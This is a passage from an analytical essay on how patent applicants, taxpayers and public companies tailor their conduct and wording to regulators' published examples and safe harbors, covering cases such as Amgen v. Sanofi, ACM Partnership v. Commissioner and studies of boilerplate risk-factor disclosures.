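The court examined the test more closely in *Centocor v. Abbott* (2011). The patent owner had disclosed the antigen, a human protein called TNF-α, and argued that under *Noelle* and the office's guidelines this was enough to describe antibodies that bound to it. The court held the claims invalid. It thought a lock and "a ring with a million keys on it" was a better analogy for an antigen and its antibody than the usual lock and key. The law firm Banner Witcoff (2017) observed, however, that the court declined to apply the guideline but did not thoroughly discredit it.

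The example therefore still had some influence when Amgen sued Sanofi and Regeneron over cholesterol-lowering drugs. Amgen's patents claimed every antibody that binds to at least one of 15 listed positions on a protein called PCSK9 and stops the protein from binding to certain receptors in the liver. The specification gave the three-dimensional structures of two such antibodies and the amino acid sequences of 22 others. At trial, the judge told the jury that describing a newly characterized antigen could be enough if producing antibodies against it was "conventional or routine". On appeal, according to Finnegan's summary, Amgen called *Noelle* a controlling precedent for this test, while Sanofi said the test had no basis in statute, science, precedent or common sense.

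The Federal Circuit sided with Sanofi on the instruction, finding that no binding precedent supported the test, which let patent owners claim antibodies by describing "something that is not the invention". The test also treated being able to make a product as having described it. The science behind the test was in dispute too. Sanofi's expert had testified that you can learn nothing about an antibody's structure from where it binds on PCSK9, and Amgen's expert had agreed. The court ordered a new trial because of the instruction and because the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence about later antibodies. It also lifted the order that would have taken the rival drug off the market.

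The USPTO responded with new guidance for examiners, which the law firm McCarter & English covered in *USPTO Issues Written Description Guidance on Antibody Claims*. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously held Amgen's claims invalid on a different ground, because Amgen hadn't explained to other scientists how to make the full range of antibodies it claimed.

The 2017 opinion doesn't show that Amgen wrote its claims from the office's example, and Amgen disclosed far more than the example required. The case is better evidence of how long an example can influence people who have no duty to follow it. Over about 16 years, the example went from a training document to a passing remark, then to an apparent rule, and finally to a jury instruction. Each court could cite the one before, and only the courts in *Centocor* and *Amgen* examined the idea closely.

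### How examiners respond to guidance

Both stories are about individual patents. In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero provide evidence on a much larger scale. They measured how the *Alice* decision and two later pieces of official guidance affected examiners.

They looked at examiners' first letters to applicants and recorded whether each one rejected the application as ineligible. They then compared 33 technology classes that had featured in court cases about abstract ideas, such as business data processing, with 382 classes that had not. In the affected classes, the rejection rate rose from 21.11 percent before *Alice* to 28.34 percent afterwards. In the others it rose from 5.42 to 6.18 percent. Subtracting one increase from the other gives a rough estimate of the decision's effect:

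(28.34 − 21.11) − (6.18 − 5.42) = 6.47 percentage points

The estimate fell to 4.66 points after Toole and Pairolero adjusted for examiner, technology, month and claim breadth. They also measured how much rejection rates varied among examiners in the same field, which gives applicants some idea of how much the outcome depends on the examiner.

| Event | Chance of an eligibility rejection | Variation among examiners |
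|---|---|---|
| *Alice* decision, June 2014 | Up 4.66 percentage points | Up 26 percent within 18 months |
| Memorandum to examiners, April 2018 | Down 1.57 points | No distinct change |
| Revised guidance, January 2019 | Down 11.6 points | Down 44 percent within 12 months |

The 2019 guidance had a large effect on examiners within a year, although no court had changed the law to match it. This supports the idea that applicants can gain by writing for the examiner. Wording also seems to matter. After *Alice*, the chance of rejection rose by a further 1.7 percentage points for an application whose language was one standard deviation more abstract. Part of that increase may be because the inventions themselves were more abstract.

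The study does not measure whether applicants changed their drafting. Toole and Pairolero expected applicants to redraft after each event, so they used only applications filed before it to keep those changes out of their results. This is why the average abstractness of applications in the affected classes hardly changed after *Alice*, from 0.02416 to 0.02419, and the figures are not evidence of how later applicants wrote. The study also does not separate the effect of worked examples from that of the rest of the guidance.

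Two other papers from the same year are related. Chien (2020), in *Parsing the Impact of Alice*, used keyword searches of office actions to count eligibility rejections, which again measures what examiners did. Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, studied applicants as well as examiners, but they looked at the effects of a court decision, *Alice*, rather than the publication of an example.

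Patent families would allow a more direct test. Like the Clinic's patents, applications in a family often share nearly the same specification but have different claims. A researcher could measure how closely diagnostic claims resembled claim 1 of Example 29 before and after May 2016, and compare the change with that in a field the example didn't cover. If the claims moved toward the example while the specifications stayed the same, applicants would probably be rewording their claims rather than changing their inventions. The researcher would still have to check whether the new claims were narrower, since applicants can also learn from examples to claim less.

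### Examples for AI inventions

The USPTO has kept publishing examples, and in July 2024 it added three for AI, numbered 47 to 49. Example 47 concerns a neural network that detects anomalies in data. One sample claim, which the office marked ineligible, covers training the network, using it to find and analyze anomalies, and outputting the results. Another covers applying the neural network to computer traffic, dropping malicious packets, and blocking further traffic from their source. The office marked that claim eligible because it improves network security.

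An applicant with an anomaly detector can learn from this pair to describe what the system does about an anomaly. If the system does block attacks, the example helps the applicant claim a practical use. But if the applicant adds the blocking step only because the office approved it, the claim starts to look like the one in *Flook*, with a convenient last step attached to some mathematics. The extra step does narrow the claim, since a competitor that detects anomalies without blocking anything would not infringe.

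The office has also begun to rely more on a real case. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a panel that included the USPTO's director overturned an eligibility rejection of a method for training a machine learning model on new tasks while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. The office made the decision precedential in November 2025 and announced matching changes to the examiners' manual the next month. A real application gives readers more facts to compare with their own applications than an invented one. But the decision binds only people inside the office, and the Federal Circuit is as free to disagree with it as it was with Example 29.

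### What applicants can fairly expect

Applicants accused of artful drafting can reasonably answer that official guidance exists for people to rely on. The Clinic pointed to a published example, explained why its claim was similar and got the answer that the example implied, all without misleading the examiner. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Medical Diagnostic Patent Ineligible Under Section 101* (2019), every claim marked eligible in Examples 1 to 36 also remained eligible under the patent office's revised guidance of January 2019. The Federal Circuit rejected one of those claims less than three months later.

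The Clinic asked the courts to give the guidance weight under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), under which judges consider how careful, consistent, expert and persuasive an agency has been. As Sterne Kessler notes, the trial judge refused to defer, partly because the guidance had not gone through formal adjudication or public notice and comment. *Brief of Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff-Appellant* (Lund, Mossoff and colleagues, 2018) supported the Clinic's appeal. The Federal Circuit said it respected the patent office's expertise but that the guidance did not bind it.

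Judges don't always dismiss these comparisons. In *Finjan v. Blue Coat* (2015), a California judge was persuaded by the similarity between a network security claim and one the office had approved. In *Xlear v. STS Health* (2015), the owner of a nasal treatment patent made a similar comparison, and its suit survived an early attempt to end it, but on other grounds. The office had granted Xlear's patent before it published the guidelines, so nobody could have written the claims to match them. A lawyer may first notice a claim's similarity to an example years after the claim was drafted.

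The argument from reliance is strongest against the USPTO itself, because it would be unfair for the office to publish Example 29 and then penalize an applicant for following it. But True Health, the company the Clinic sued, had no part in the exchange with the examiner, and it would have lost a defense if the court had honored the office's mistake. An agency can promise not to enforce a rule against a firm that follows its example, but a promise that takes away someone else's defense is much harder to justify. The Clinic's position is therefore weaker than that of a lender that follows one of the CFPB's examples, where the regulation itself treats following the example as compliance.

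The office also deserves some of the blame, since the Federal Circuit had decided *Ariosa* the year before Example 29 appeared. Critics who sided with patent owners mostly blamed the courts. IPWatchdog's *Latest CAFC Ruling in Cleveland Clinic Case Confirms That USPTO's 101 Guidance* (2019) called the outlook for innovative institutions like the Clinic "bleak" unless Congress changed the law.

For an individual applicant, matching an example may still be sensible. Few patents reach court, so the examiner's decision is usually the last one, and a granted patent can bring in license fees or discourage competitors even if a judge might not uphold it. But the patents that do reach court tend to be valuable, so their owners have the most to lose. Sterne Kessler warned after the 2019 ruling that strict adherence to the office's examples "is not a guarantee of valid patent claims". The firm had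 earlier advised arguing from the court-made test as well as from the example, and being careful about describing techniques as routine. An applicant who is too reluctant to describe techniques as routine may leave out facts a court would need.

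## Tax safe harbors, where firms arrange the facts to fit

The Cleveland Clinic could change the wording of its patent claim but not what it had discovered. A company that wants a particular tax result can change the deal itself, perhaps by taking payment in shares instead of cash, and then describe the new deal truthfully on its return. The tax authority can often check the return against contracts and bank records, so a company whose return matches the conditions of a tax rule has often really met them. The deal may still not be the kind lawmakers wanted to favor. They choose conditions that usually accompany such deals, and a clever planner can sometimes meet those conditions with a different kind of deal.

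### Inside the line and outside it

A safe harbor settles the cases inside its boundary and leaves the rest to the general law. For example, American owners of business property can put off tax by swapping it for similar property. Some need to buy the new property before they can sell the old one, so an intermediary holds the new one until the sale. In 2000 the IRS announced that it would not challenge such an arrangement if the intermediary held the property for no more than 180 days. In *Estate of Bartell v. Commissioner* (2016), a drugstore company won even though its intermediary held the property for about 17 months. But the exchange was older than the safe harbor, and the judge gave no opinion on how long an intermediary could hold property in newer exchanges.

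Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, argues that safe harbors create different incentives from their reverse, "sure shipwrecks", which declare certain conduct unlawful and leave everything else undecided. Her example of a safe harbor, which she repeats in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), involves lobbyists who buy food and drink for public officials. If the government promises not to question anyone who spends up to $10, lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10. Someone who would have spent $25 cuts back to be safe, and someone who would have bought a $4 coffee can add a sandwich without worrying.

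Suppose instead that the government announces that spending more than $50 is always illegal. A lobbyist who would have spent $80 now has to spend $50 or less. But the lobbyist with the $4 coffee has no reason to spend more, because the government hasn't promised that $49 is fine. A safe harbor can therefore draw people to its boundary from both sides, while a sure shipwreck mostly moves those who would have been over the limit.

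Morse became interested in the subject during eight years as a tax lawyer. She saw clients tailor merger terms to fit a safe harbor that guaranteed favorable capital gains treatment, even when the law didn't require them to.

### The better deal that a firm turns down

An invented sale shows why they might do this. Alder is selling a subsidiary, and the tax rate is 20 percent if the sale qualifies for favorable treatment and 35 percent if it doesn't. A deal that meets every condition of a safe harbor would bring in $10 million, or $8 million after tax. The buyer would pay $10.6 million for a deal with different terms, which suit both companies better but fall outside the safe harbor. Alder would need a legal opinion costing $100,000, and there is some chance, p, that the IRS would successfully challenge the treatment. In millions of dollars, the second deal is worth

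10.6 × 0.80 − 10.6 × 0.15 × p − 0.10 = 8.38 − 1.59p

At a 10 percent chance of losing, that comes to $8.22 million, so Alder should take the better deal. At 30 percent it comes to $7.90 million, and the safe harbor is worth more. The two are equal at about 24 percent. If losing also brought a penalty of 40 percent of the unpaid tax, the break-even point would fall to about 17 percent. A company that dislikes risk would choose the safe harbor at a lower chance of losing, and so might an adviser who expects blame for a lost case but no credit for an extra $200,000.

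When Alder chooses the safe harbor, its tax return is accurate and the government has no grounds to object. But the other deal would have created $600,000 more value, which nobody gets.

### Evidence of crowding at the line

Good measurements of taxpayers at the edge of a tax safe harbor are hard to find, and the clearest figures in Morse's work come from schools. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education policies would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell by about a quarter, from 11.7 to 8.6 percent. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

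The average is suggestively close to the threshold, but it doesn't show how many individual districts ended up near 8.5 percent, and without a comparison group we can't tell what would have happened otherwise. The direction of the change still suggests that the threshold influenced districts, which had no instruction to stop at 8.5 percent. Children who needed help could miss out on it because of a threshold that was only supposed to reassure administrators.

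The best-known tax evidence concerns a related kind of boundary, the incomes at which the US marginal tax rate changes. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), the economist Emmanuel Saez tested whether taxpayers cluster at these incomes. One is in the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. For a parent with one child, the credit grew by 34 cents with each dollar earned up to $8,580, in 2008 dollars, and then stopped growing. Saez sorted tax returns into narrow income bands and found a clear cluster around that point, but only among self-employed people.

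Employers report their workers' wages to the IRS, whereas the self-employed largely report their own income. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. Some of the self-employed may have changed how much they worked, but employees' incomes didn't pile up in the same way, which suggests that many of the self-employed changed only the number on the form. That makes them more like Cedar, which pasted in the regulator's paragraph, than like a company that restructures a merger. The point where a credit stops growing offers no legal protection, so the study can't show how strongly a safe harbor attracts taxpayers. It does suggest that taxpayers will change what they report, rather than what they do, when nobody else has a record of it.

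### Who gains, and who misreads the line

*Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (Cauble, 2015) compares safe harbors with rules and standards to work out why lawmakers use them. Safe harbors are useful largely because they tell taxpayers the answer before they act, which most helps those who seek advice first. *Unsophisticated Taxpayers, Rules Versus Standards, and Form Versus Substance* (Cauble, 2021) argues that making tax depend more on rules and on a deal's form simplifies matters for people who study the law first but can complicate them for people who don't. A large company's lawyers will find the 180-day limit and plan the exchange around it, while a shop owner may learn of it only after closing the sale.

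People who know about a safe harbor can also mistake its boundary for the limit of the law. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) warns that this mistake can cause "collateral harm" to people outside the safe harbor. She thinks this harm is especially likely when an intermediary, such as an employer or a school district, applies the safe harbor to someone else. The intermediary avoids the risk and the cost of checking, and the other person bears the loss.

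Simpler explanations may not fix this. *Non-Experts & Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) studied how ordinary people interpret guidance written for them and found that some of their misconceptions were predictable, but others differed from what legal experts might expect. An agency that has only experts review its examples may miss the unexpected misconceptions.

### How Colgate met every condition and lost

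The Third Circuit's *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner* (1998) is about a transaction that planners built around a tax regulation. A seller who is paid over several years can usually pay tax as the money arrives, subtracting part of the property's original cost from each payment. But if the price depends on future events, nobody knows the total or how much of each payment is profit. The Senate Finance Committee's *Installment Sales Revision Act of 1980* (1980) supported letting these sellers spread their tax anyway, and the Treasury wrote the regulation to set rules for doing so.

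Under those rules, if the total price is unknown but the payment period is fixed, the seller divides the original cost equally among the years in which payments may arrive. In one of the Treasury's examples, a landowner who paid $5 million for a property sells it for a tenth of its gross yield over five years. The landowner subtracts $1 million from each year's payment and pays tax on the rest. This is reasonable for a farm, where the payments might be roughly equal. It gives strange results if most of the money comes in the first year, because the seller then reports a large profit at once and a large loss later. Few sellers would want that unless someone else could report the profit.

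In 1988 the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive made a capital gain of about $105 million by selling a subsidiary. The investment bank Merrill Lynch proposed a partnership, ACM, that would produce losses to offset the gain. Colgate's first reaction was that the plan had no business purpose apart from tax, so the final version also had the partnership buy some of Colgate's own debt. The partners were subsidiaries of Colgate, Merrill Lynch and a Dutch bank, and the Dutch bank's subsidiary owed no US tax on its share of the profit.

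| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The partners contribute cash | Dutch bank's subsidiary $169.4 million, Colgate's $35 million, Merrill Lynch's $0.6 million |
| November 3, 1989 | ACM buys notes issued by Citicorp | $205 million |
| November 27, 1989 | ACM sells most of the notes to two banks | $175 million of notes, for $140 million in cash and a set of new notes worth about $35 million |
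| December 1989 | Colgate's subsidiary receives some of the new notes and sells them | Claimed loss of $32.4 million |
| 1991 | The Dutch bank's subsidiary leaves the partnership | Colgate's side now holds nearly all of it |
| December 1991 | ACM sells the remaining new notes | About $11 million received, claimed loss of $85 million |

The planners had fitted each piece to the regulation. Congress had barred installment treatment for publicly traded securities, so ACM bought privately placed notes. The new notes would make payments for five years that rose and fell with LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, so nobody could state the total price. Payments could arrive in six tax years, counting 1989, which gave these results in millions of dollars:

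Cost counted in 1989 = 175 / 6 = 29.2

Taxable gain in 1989 = 140 − 29.2 = 110.8

Cost left in the new notes = 175 − 29.2 = 145.8

ACM had sold $175 million of notes for about $175 million, but for tax purposes it had gained $110.8 million. It also held notes worth $35 million with a tax cost of $145.8 million, so it could claim a loss of about the same size by selling them. Nearly 83 percent of the gain went to the Dutch bank's subsidiary. After the subsidiary left the partnership, almost all the remaining loss went to Colgate. Colgate claimed about $98 million in losses after subtracting its share of the earlier gain.

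The IRS disallowed the losses, and the Tax Court agreed in 1997. The court assumed, without deciding, that the foreign partner was a real partner and not just a lender. On appeal, ACM argued that its transactions satisfied every requirement of the regulation, but the Third Circuit held that this wasn't enough. ACM had bought the Citicorp notes so that it could sell them, and it sold them 24 days later for about what it had paid, so the two steps had hardly changed its economic position. ACM also argued that the LIBOR notes protected it against changes in interest rates, but the judges did not accept that as a reason to allow the tax losses.

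The court did allow ACM to deduct about $6 million that it had actually lost when the LIBOR notes fell in value. Judge Theodore McKee dissented. He thought the sales were real and suspected that the majority was applying something like a "smell test". Other companies had bought similar plans from Merrill Lynch. In 2000 another appeals court rejected the version used by AlliedSignal, an industrial company, ruling that its partnership with the Dutch bank's affiliates wasn't genuine.

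ACM would pass the test for drafting to the template, because its return would presumably have reported a cash sale if it had sold the notes for cash alone. But ACM had arranged the deal itself to fit the regulation. To catch that, someone has to ask whether the firm would have done the same thing without the reward. Birch, which set up a supplier scoring system after reading the regulator's sample, might not have done so without the reward either. But Birch's system keeps finding weak suppliers after the filing date, whereas ACM's purchase and sale achieved almost nothing apart from the tax result.

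### Rules against empty compliance

An anti-abuse rule lets the government deny a benefit to someone who meets a law's literal conditions but defeats its purpose. American courts developed the idea themselves, notably in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), where a taxpayer created a company and dissolved it within days to receive shares at a lower tax rate. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* discusses these cases alongside the ordinary principle that taxpayers may rely on detailed rules when they plan.

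The Treasury wrote a broad anti-abuse rule for partnerships in 1994, but it generally applied from May of that year, too late for ACM's transactions. Under the Treasury's *Sec. 1.701-2 Anti-abuse rule*, a partnership must be genuine, each transaction must have a substantial business purpose, and its form must match its substance. The IRS can recast a transaction if a principal purpose is to cut the partners' combined tax substantially in a way that conflicts with the intent of partnership tax law. The rule lists factors for judging this. Diver doubted that lists of unweighted factors add much clarity, but the rule also contains worked examples, some of which describe arrangements that fail.

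In one approved example, a company and an individual form a limited partnership to run a real business, partly to avoid a separate tax on the business. The Treasury accepts this because partnership law exists to allow it. One of the rejected examples looks a lot like ACM. A foreign company contributes 90 percent of a partnership's money, and an American company contributes most of the rest. The partnership buys equipment, leases it out and sells the right to the rent for a lump sum. Most of that income goes to the foreign company, which then leaves the partnership. The partnership later sells the equipment at a loss, 99 percent of which goes to the American company.

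The rejected example is less helpful than it appears because it assumes that the partners planned to generate artificial losses, which an IRS examiner would have to establish in a real case. A company can't avoid the example by using notes instead of equipment, but an honest company with a similar structure can't be sure that the example doesn't apply to it.

Congress put the wider economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, explain that when the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass both parts of a test. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. Hodes and Silva (2026), in *Codified Economic Substance*, note that undisclosed transactions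 that fail carry a 40 percent penalty with strict liability, so good faith is no defense. In 2022 the IRS also stopped requiring its staff to get senior approval before raising the doctrine.

### The case for anti-abuse rules, and what they cost in certainty

The legal scholar David Weisbach made the case for anti-abuse rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Any simple rule gives the wrong answer for some unusual transactions, and because taxpayers choose their transactions, the ones a rule gets wrong in their favor become common. The regulation on uncertain prices worked tolerably for people selling land until Merrill Lynch found a way to exploit its treatment of large first payments. Without an anti-abuse rule, the government has to patch each gap, and each patch makes the law longer and may open another gap. Weisbach concludes that adding a vague anti-abuse rule can make the whole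 system simpler, because the precise rules no longer have to cover every trick.

The usual objection is that taxpayers can no longer rely on the wording of the rules. According to *Partnerships and Tax Avoidance*, tax practitioners attacked the proposed partnership rule almost continuously for seven months. Most thought the final version was much better, but Crnkovich, in *Final partnership anti-abuse regulations*, still expected it to create uncertainty for many transactions. NTUF, a taxpayers' group, makes the same complaint about section 7701(o). Many ordinary deals have both tax and business reasons, so a doctrine without clear limits could reach any of them.

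A recent case gives taxpayers a little more protection. Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)* (2025) reports that in *Patel v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court unanimously held that judges must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying its two-part test. If Congress offers a tax benefit to encourage something that nobody would do without it, a company that accepts the offer would fail a test of non-tax purpose. The relevance step lets a judge recognize that Congress intended the company to benefit. But section 7701(o) doesn't list the transactions to which the doctrine is relevant, so some of the uncertainty has moved to the question of relevance.

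Weisbach has also argued that society loses little when uncertainty discourages tax planning, since planning moves money around without producing anything. His argument is convincing for ACM but less so for Alder, which might give up a sale worth $600,000 more because it fears an anti-abuse challenge. How often this happens depends on how well companies can predict the courts. Blank and Staudt (2012), in *Corporate Shams*, found that more than a century of opinions shows where legal planning turns into abuse. But Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, observes that the usual tests weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case but ignore the particular statute, that some judges consider the statute anyway, and that the results are inconsistent.

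Vague rules don't reliably make taxpayers careful, either. Raskolnikov concludes in *Probabilistic Compliance* that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions as well as greater private gains. This supports offering a safe harbor for common deals, so that Alder knows the $10 million sale is safe, even where an anti-abuse rule covers the rest.

More examples would help honest companies, but they would also show planners where the line is. In 2010 the Treasury finished another partnership anti-abuse rule, on how partners divide the tax on property they contribute. Commenters asked for examples of transactions the rule would catch, and of transactions it would allow but the 1994 rule would not. The Treasury adopted the rule unchanged because applying it required a "factually intensive analysis" (Federal Register, 2010). Partners with less than 10 percent of a partnership had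 asked for an exemption, which would also have set a clear boundary, but the IRS refused (The Tax Adviser, 2010).

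## Securities risk factors, where general wording is safer than specific wording

A safe harbor in American securities law protects public companies from some investor lawsuits over their forecasts, mainly on the condition that they publish suitable warnings alongside them. Judges decide whether the warnings are suitable largely by reading them, whereas the IRS could compare Merrill Lynch's account of the deal it arranged to fit a tax regulation with bank records. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have told companies to avoid boilerplate in these warnings. Companies still use it, and studies of court rulings and SEC reviews suggest that it serves them fairly well.

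### A safe harbor made of warnings

Suppose Alder, a publicly traded company, tells investors that it expects sales to grow by 10 percent next year. Sales fall instead, the share price drops, and investors sue, saying the forecast misled them. By 1995 Congress was worried that suits like this were discouraging managers from making forecasts at all. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of that year protects a forecast if it is accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ. If the warnings qualify, the judge will typically dismiss the claim early, without asking what the managers believed. Otherwise, the investors may be able to investigate what the managers knew, which can mean an expensive search through the company's documents.

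The protection covers only statements about the future, so it doesn't excuse a false statement about the present. It also excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells its shares to the public.

Congress left "meaningful" undefined. According to *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014), the report accompanying the act stated that boilerplate would not be enough, and courts then rejected warnings that were cursory or too cryptic for an average investor. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), an appeals court objected to a company whose "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". This is very close to asking whether different facts would have led to different text. But the act doesn't require a company to list every risk, or even to name the one that eventually makes its forecast wrong.

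In 2005 the SEC began requiring most public companies to describe their most significant risks, known as risk factors, in Item 1A of the annual report (Form 10-K) and to report material changes each quarter. The SEC asks companies to use plain language and leave out risks that could affect any company.

SEC staff review each company's periodic filings at least once every three years. If something looks unclear or incomplete, they send a comment letter, and the company normally has ten business days to respond. The SEC publishes the whole exchange, but no sooner than 20 days after it ends (Bills, Cating and colleagues, 2024, *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms*). Competitors can then read what the staff objected to and how the company answered.

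### What judges and SEC staff let through

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examined whether courts and SEC staff follow the official advice against boilerplate. It compared their decisions with the length, lack of specificity and standardization of companies' risk factors. Specificity was measured by counting how often the text named people, organizations, places, dates or amounts. Standardization was the share of the text in sentences that relied on three-word phrases common in the company's industry. A text can be standardized without being vague, and the correlation between standardization and lack of specificity was only 22 percent.

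The working version of the study, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), used 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge explicitly ruled on the company's warnings. It also checked which of 33,725 annual company filings drew an SEC comment letter about risk factors. The table compares a text at the 25th percentile on each feature with one at the 75th.

| Feature of the risk factors | Chance that a judge finds them inadequate | Chance of an SEC comment letter |
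|---|---|---|
| Longer | Down 7.6 percent | No clear link |
| Less specific | Down 13.7 percent | Weak link, which disappears when the analysis includes standardization |
| More standard for the industry | No clear link | Down about 0.5 percent |

Judges were more lenient toward vague text, and SEC staff toward text that resembled competitors'. The result for judges is larger, although the link with length weakened once Cazier and colleagues accounted for the topics each company covered. The SEC result is small. Staff sent letters about risk factors in only 1,607 of the company-years, or 4.8 percent, and even if the 0.5 percent means half a percentage point, it is only about a tenth of that. The result held among companies that had received some SEC letter that year, which excluded companies the staff had never reviewed. But wording common across the whole economy made no difference, so the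 benefit with SEC staff seems to come only from resembling competitors.

The letters themselves are much closer to the official advice. Cazier and colleagues read 200 of them and found that the most frequent complaint was a lack of specificity. The likely explanation is that the SEC organizes its reviewers by industry. A reviewer who reads dozens of drug companies' reports gets used to how those companies write and notices a report that is different. The reviewer may then ask for more detail, but only after deciding to write to that company.

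Cazier and colleagues warn that these correlations may not be causal. A company with long, general risk factors may also have better lawyers, who could win more rulings for other reasons. The court sample includes only companies that investors had sued, so it can't show which wording prevents lawsuits.

### Why a general warning covers more

There is a simple reason why vague warnings might do better in court. Suppose Alder has to choose between two warnings to accompany its sales forecast. The narrow one names its only chip maker and its largest customer, and explains what would happen if it lost either. The broad one mentions that changes in supply, demand, competition or regulation could reduce sales. The narrow warning covers 60 percent of the ways in which sales might disappoint, and the broad one covers 95 percent. Judges dislike vagueness, so when a warning covers what actually happened,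 they accept the narrow one 95 percent of the time and the broad one only 75 percent. The chance that each protects Alder is

Narrow warning: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

Broad warning: 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71

The narrow warning would be safer only if judges rejected the broad one more than 40 percent of the time. This exaggerates the importance of coverage, since the law doesn't require Alder to predict the exact cause of its trouble. But when judges did find warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk.

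Alder could also publish both warnings, which would protect it better than either one alone but make its report longer. Judges sometimes count length in a company's favor. A judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola remarked that its risk factors were specific and ran to more than eight pages. The SEC also favors additions. It asked the company to add a risk factor in 57 of the 200 letters that Cazier and colleagues read, and to remove one in only 7.

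Specific warnings have drawbacks, which may explain why companies don't add them to general ones more often, even if using both is best in court. A specific warning would tell Alder's competitors, and the supplier itself, how much Alder depends on one chip maker. A sentence such as "this supplier makes 60 percent of our chips" is also a statement about the present, so the safe harbor doesn't protect it if it is wrong, and someone has to keep it up to date.

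### Whose words companies copy

The SEC gives companies very little text to copy, and they have found their templates elsewhere. The SEC's rule doesn't require any particular risk factor, and in 2019 the agency deleted the rule's few sample risks, such as a lack of operating history.

Courts are one source of model wording for risk factors. In a 2015 case against Fusion-io, a data storage company, the judge accepted warnings that were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit" in earlier cases. A warning that has survived a lawsuit works much like a regulator's worked example, since lawyers can see the text, the facts and the decision. Cazier and colleagues found that after a judge accepts a company's risk factors, others in the industry borrow the wording more often, and that rulings on risk factors also prompt these companies to lengthen their own. This is better evidence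 that companies copy approved wording than matching text alone, because the borrowing follows the approval. It doesn't show that the warnings were untrue of the companies that borrowed them.

A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and another of SEC comments, so it can estimate how likely a client's draft is to draw a comment letter from the SEC.

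The Covid-19 pandemic made copying between companies easier to see, because thousands of them had to describe the same new risk within a few weeks. SEC staff published an illustrative list of possible effects and asked companies to tailor their disclosures (LexBlog, 2020). Lawyers offered more direct help, including a sample risk factor in Securities Law Blog's *Disclosures Related To COVID-19* and a suggestion from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner to check competitors' recent filings. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (2020), the most common kind of disclosure from January to May 2020, at 59 percent, was a disclaimer attached to a forecast. Many companies had simply added the virus to a generic list of things that could go wrong.

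In *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard examined the quarterly and annual reports of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. On several measures of similarity, they found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. The copied text was slow to change, even after the facts had changed.

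The slow updating is more damning than the early copying, since in March 2020 nobody knew much and the virus threatened almost everyone. By 2023 the pandemic had affected a cruise line and a maker of video-call software very differently, and their risk factors should have reflected that. Choi and his co-authors conclude that companies tailor their disclosures only when doing so benefits them beyond satisfying the SEC's general demands. SEC staff objected early in the pandemic, and National Law Review noted in 2020 that comment letters on Covid-19 had focused on a lack of detail.

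There is much more evidence that companies copy their peers than that they copy the SEC, and court approval seems to affect which peers' wording spreads. Even in the Covid-19 case, two companies with the same paragraph may have taken it from each other or from the same law firm's sample, and we can't tell which from the text alone. Risk factors therefore change the argument about published examples slightly. Companies may still imitate one another when a regulator publishes no model text, because they can see which texts have passed.

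### When the SEC criticizes a competitor

Comment letters seem to have the opposite effect from court approval. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no letter about their risk factors changed that text more the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. When the SEC had commented on the industry leader's, these companies also disclosed more company-specific information, measured as the text left after removing wording shared with their industry or the wider market.

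The companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive SEC comments. Cazier and colleagues, by contrast, found no such benefit from specificity. The two studies define specificity differently, one by counting names and numbers and the other by removing shared language. Their research questions also differ, because Brown and colleagues looked at companies responding to a criticism the SEC had just made, when its staff were presumably watching for the same problem elsewhere.

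When a court accepts a company's warning, other companies can copy the wording. When a letter tells an industry leader to explain how a new tariff affects its factories, other companies have to answer the same question about their own factories. A competitor could still copy the leader's answer, which is published with the letter, but the increase in specific text suggests that many companies did more than copy. The study didn't check whether the added details were true.

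It is less clear how the criticism spreads from one firm to another. Bills and colleagues studied goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. When an accounting firm's other clients had received SEC comment letters about goodwill, a client with doubtful goodwill was more likely to write it down, even before the letters became public. But they point out that Brown and colleagues looked for a similar effect of shared auditors on risk factors and found none after accounting for industry. The difference is not very surprising, because auditors check goodwill but don't audit risk factors.

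### What boilerplate costs a company going public

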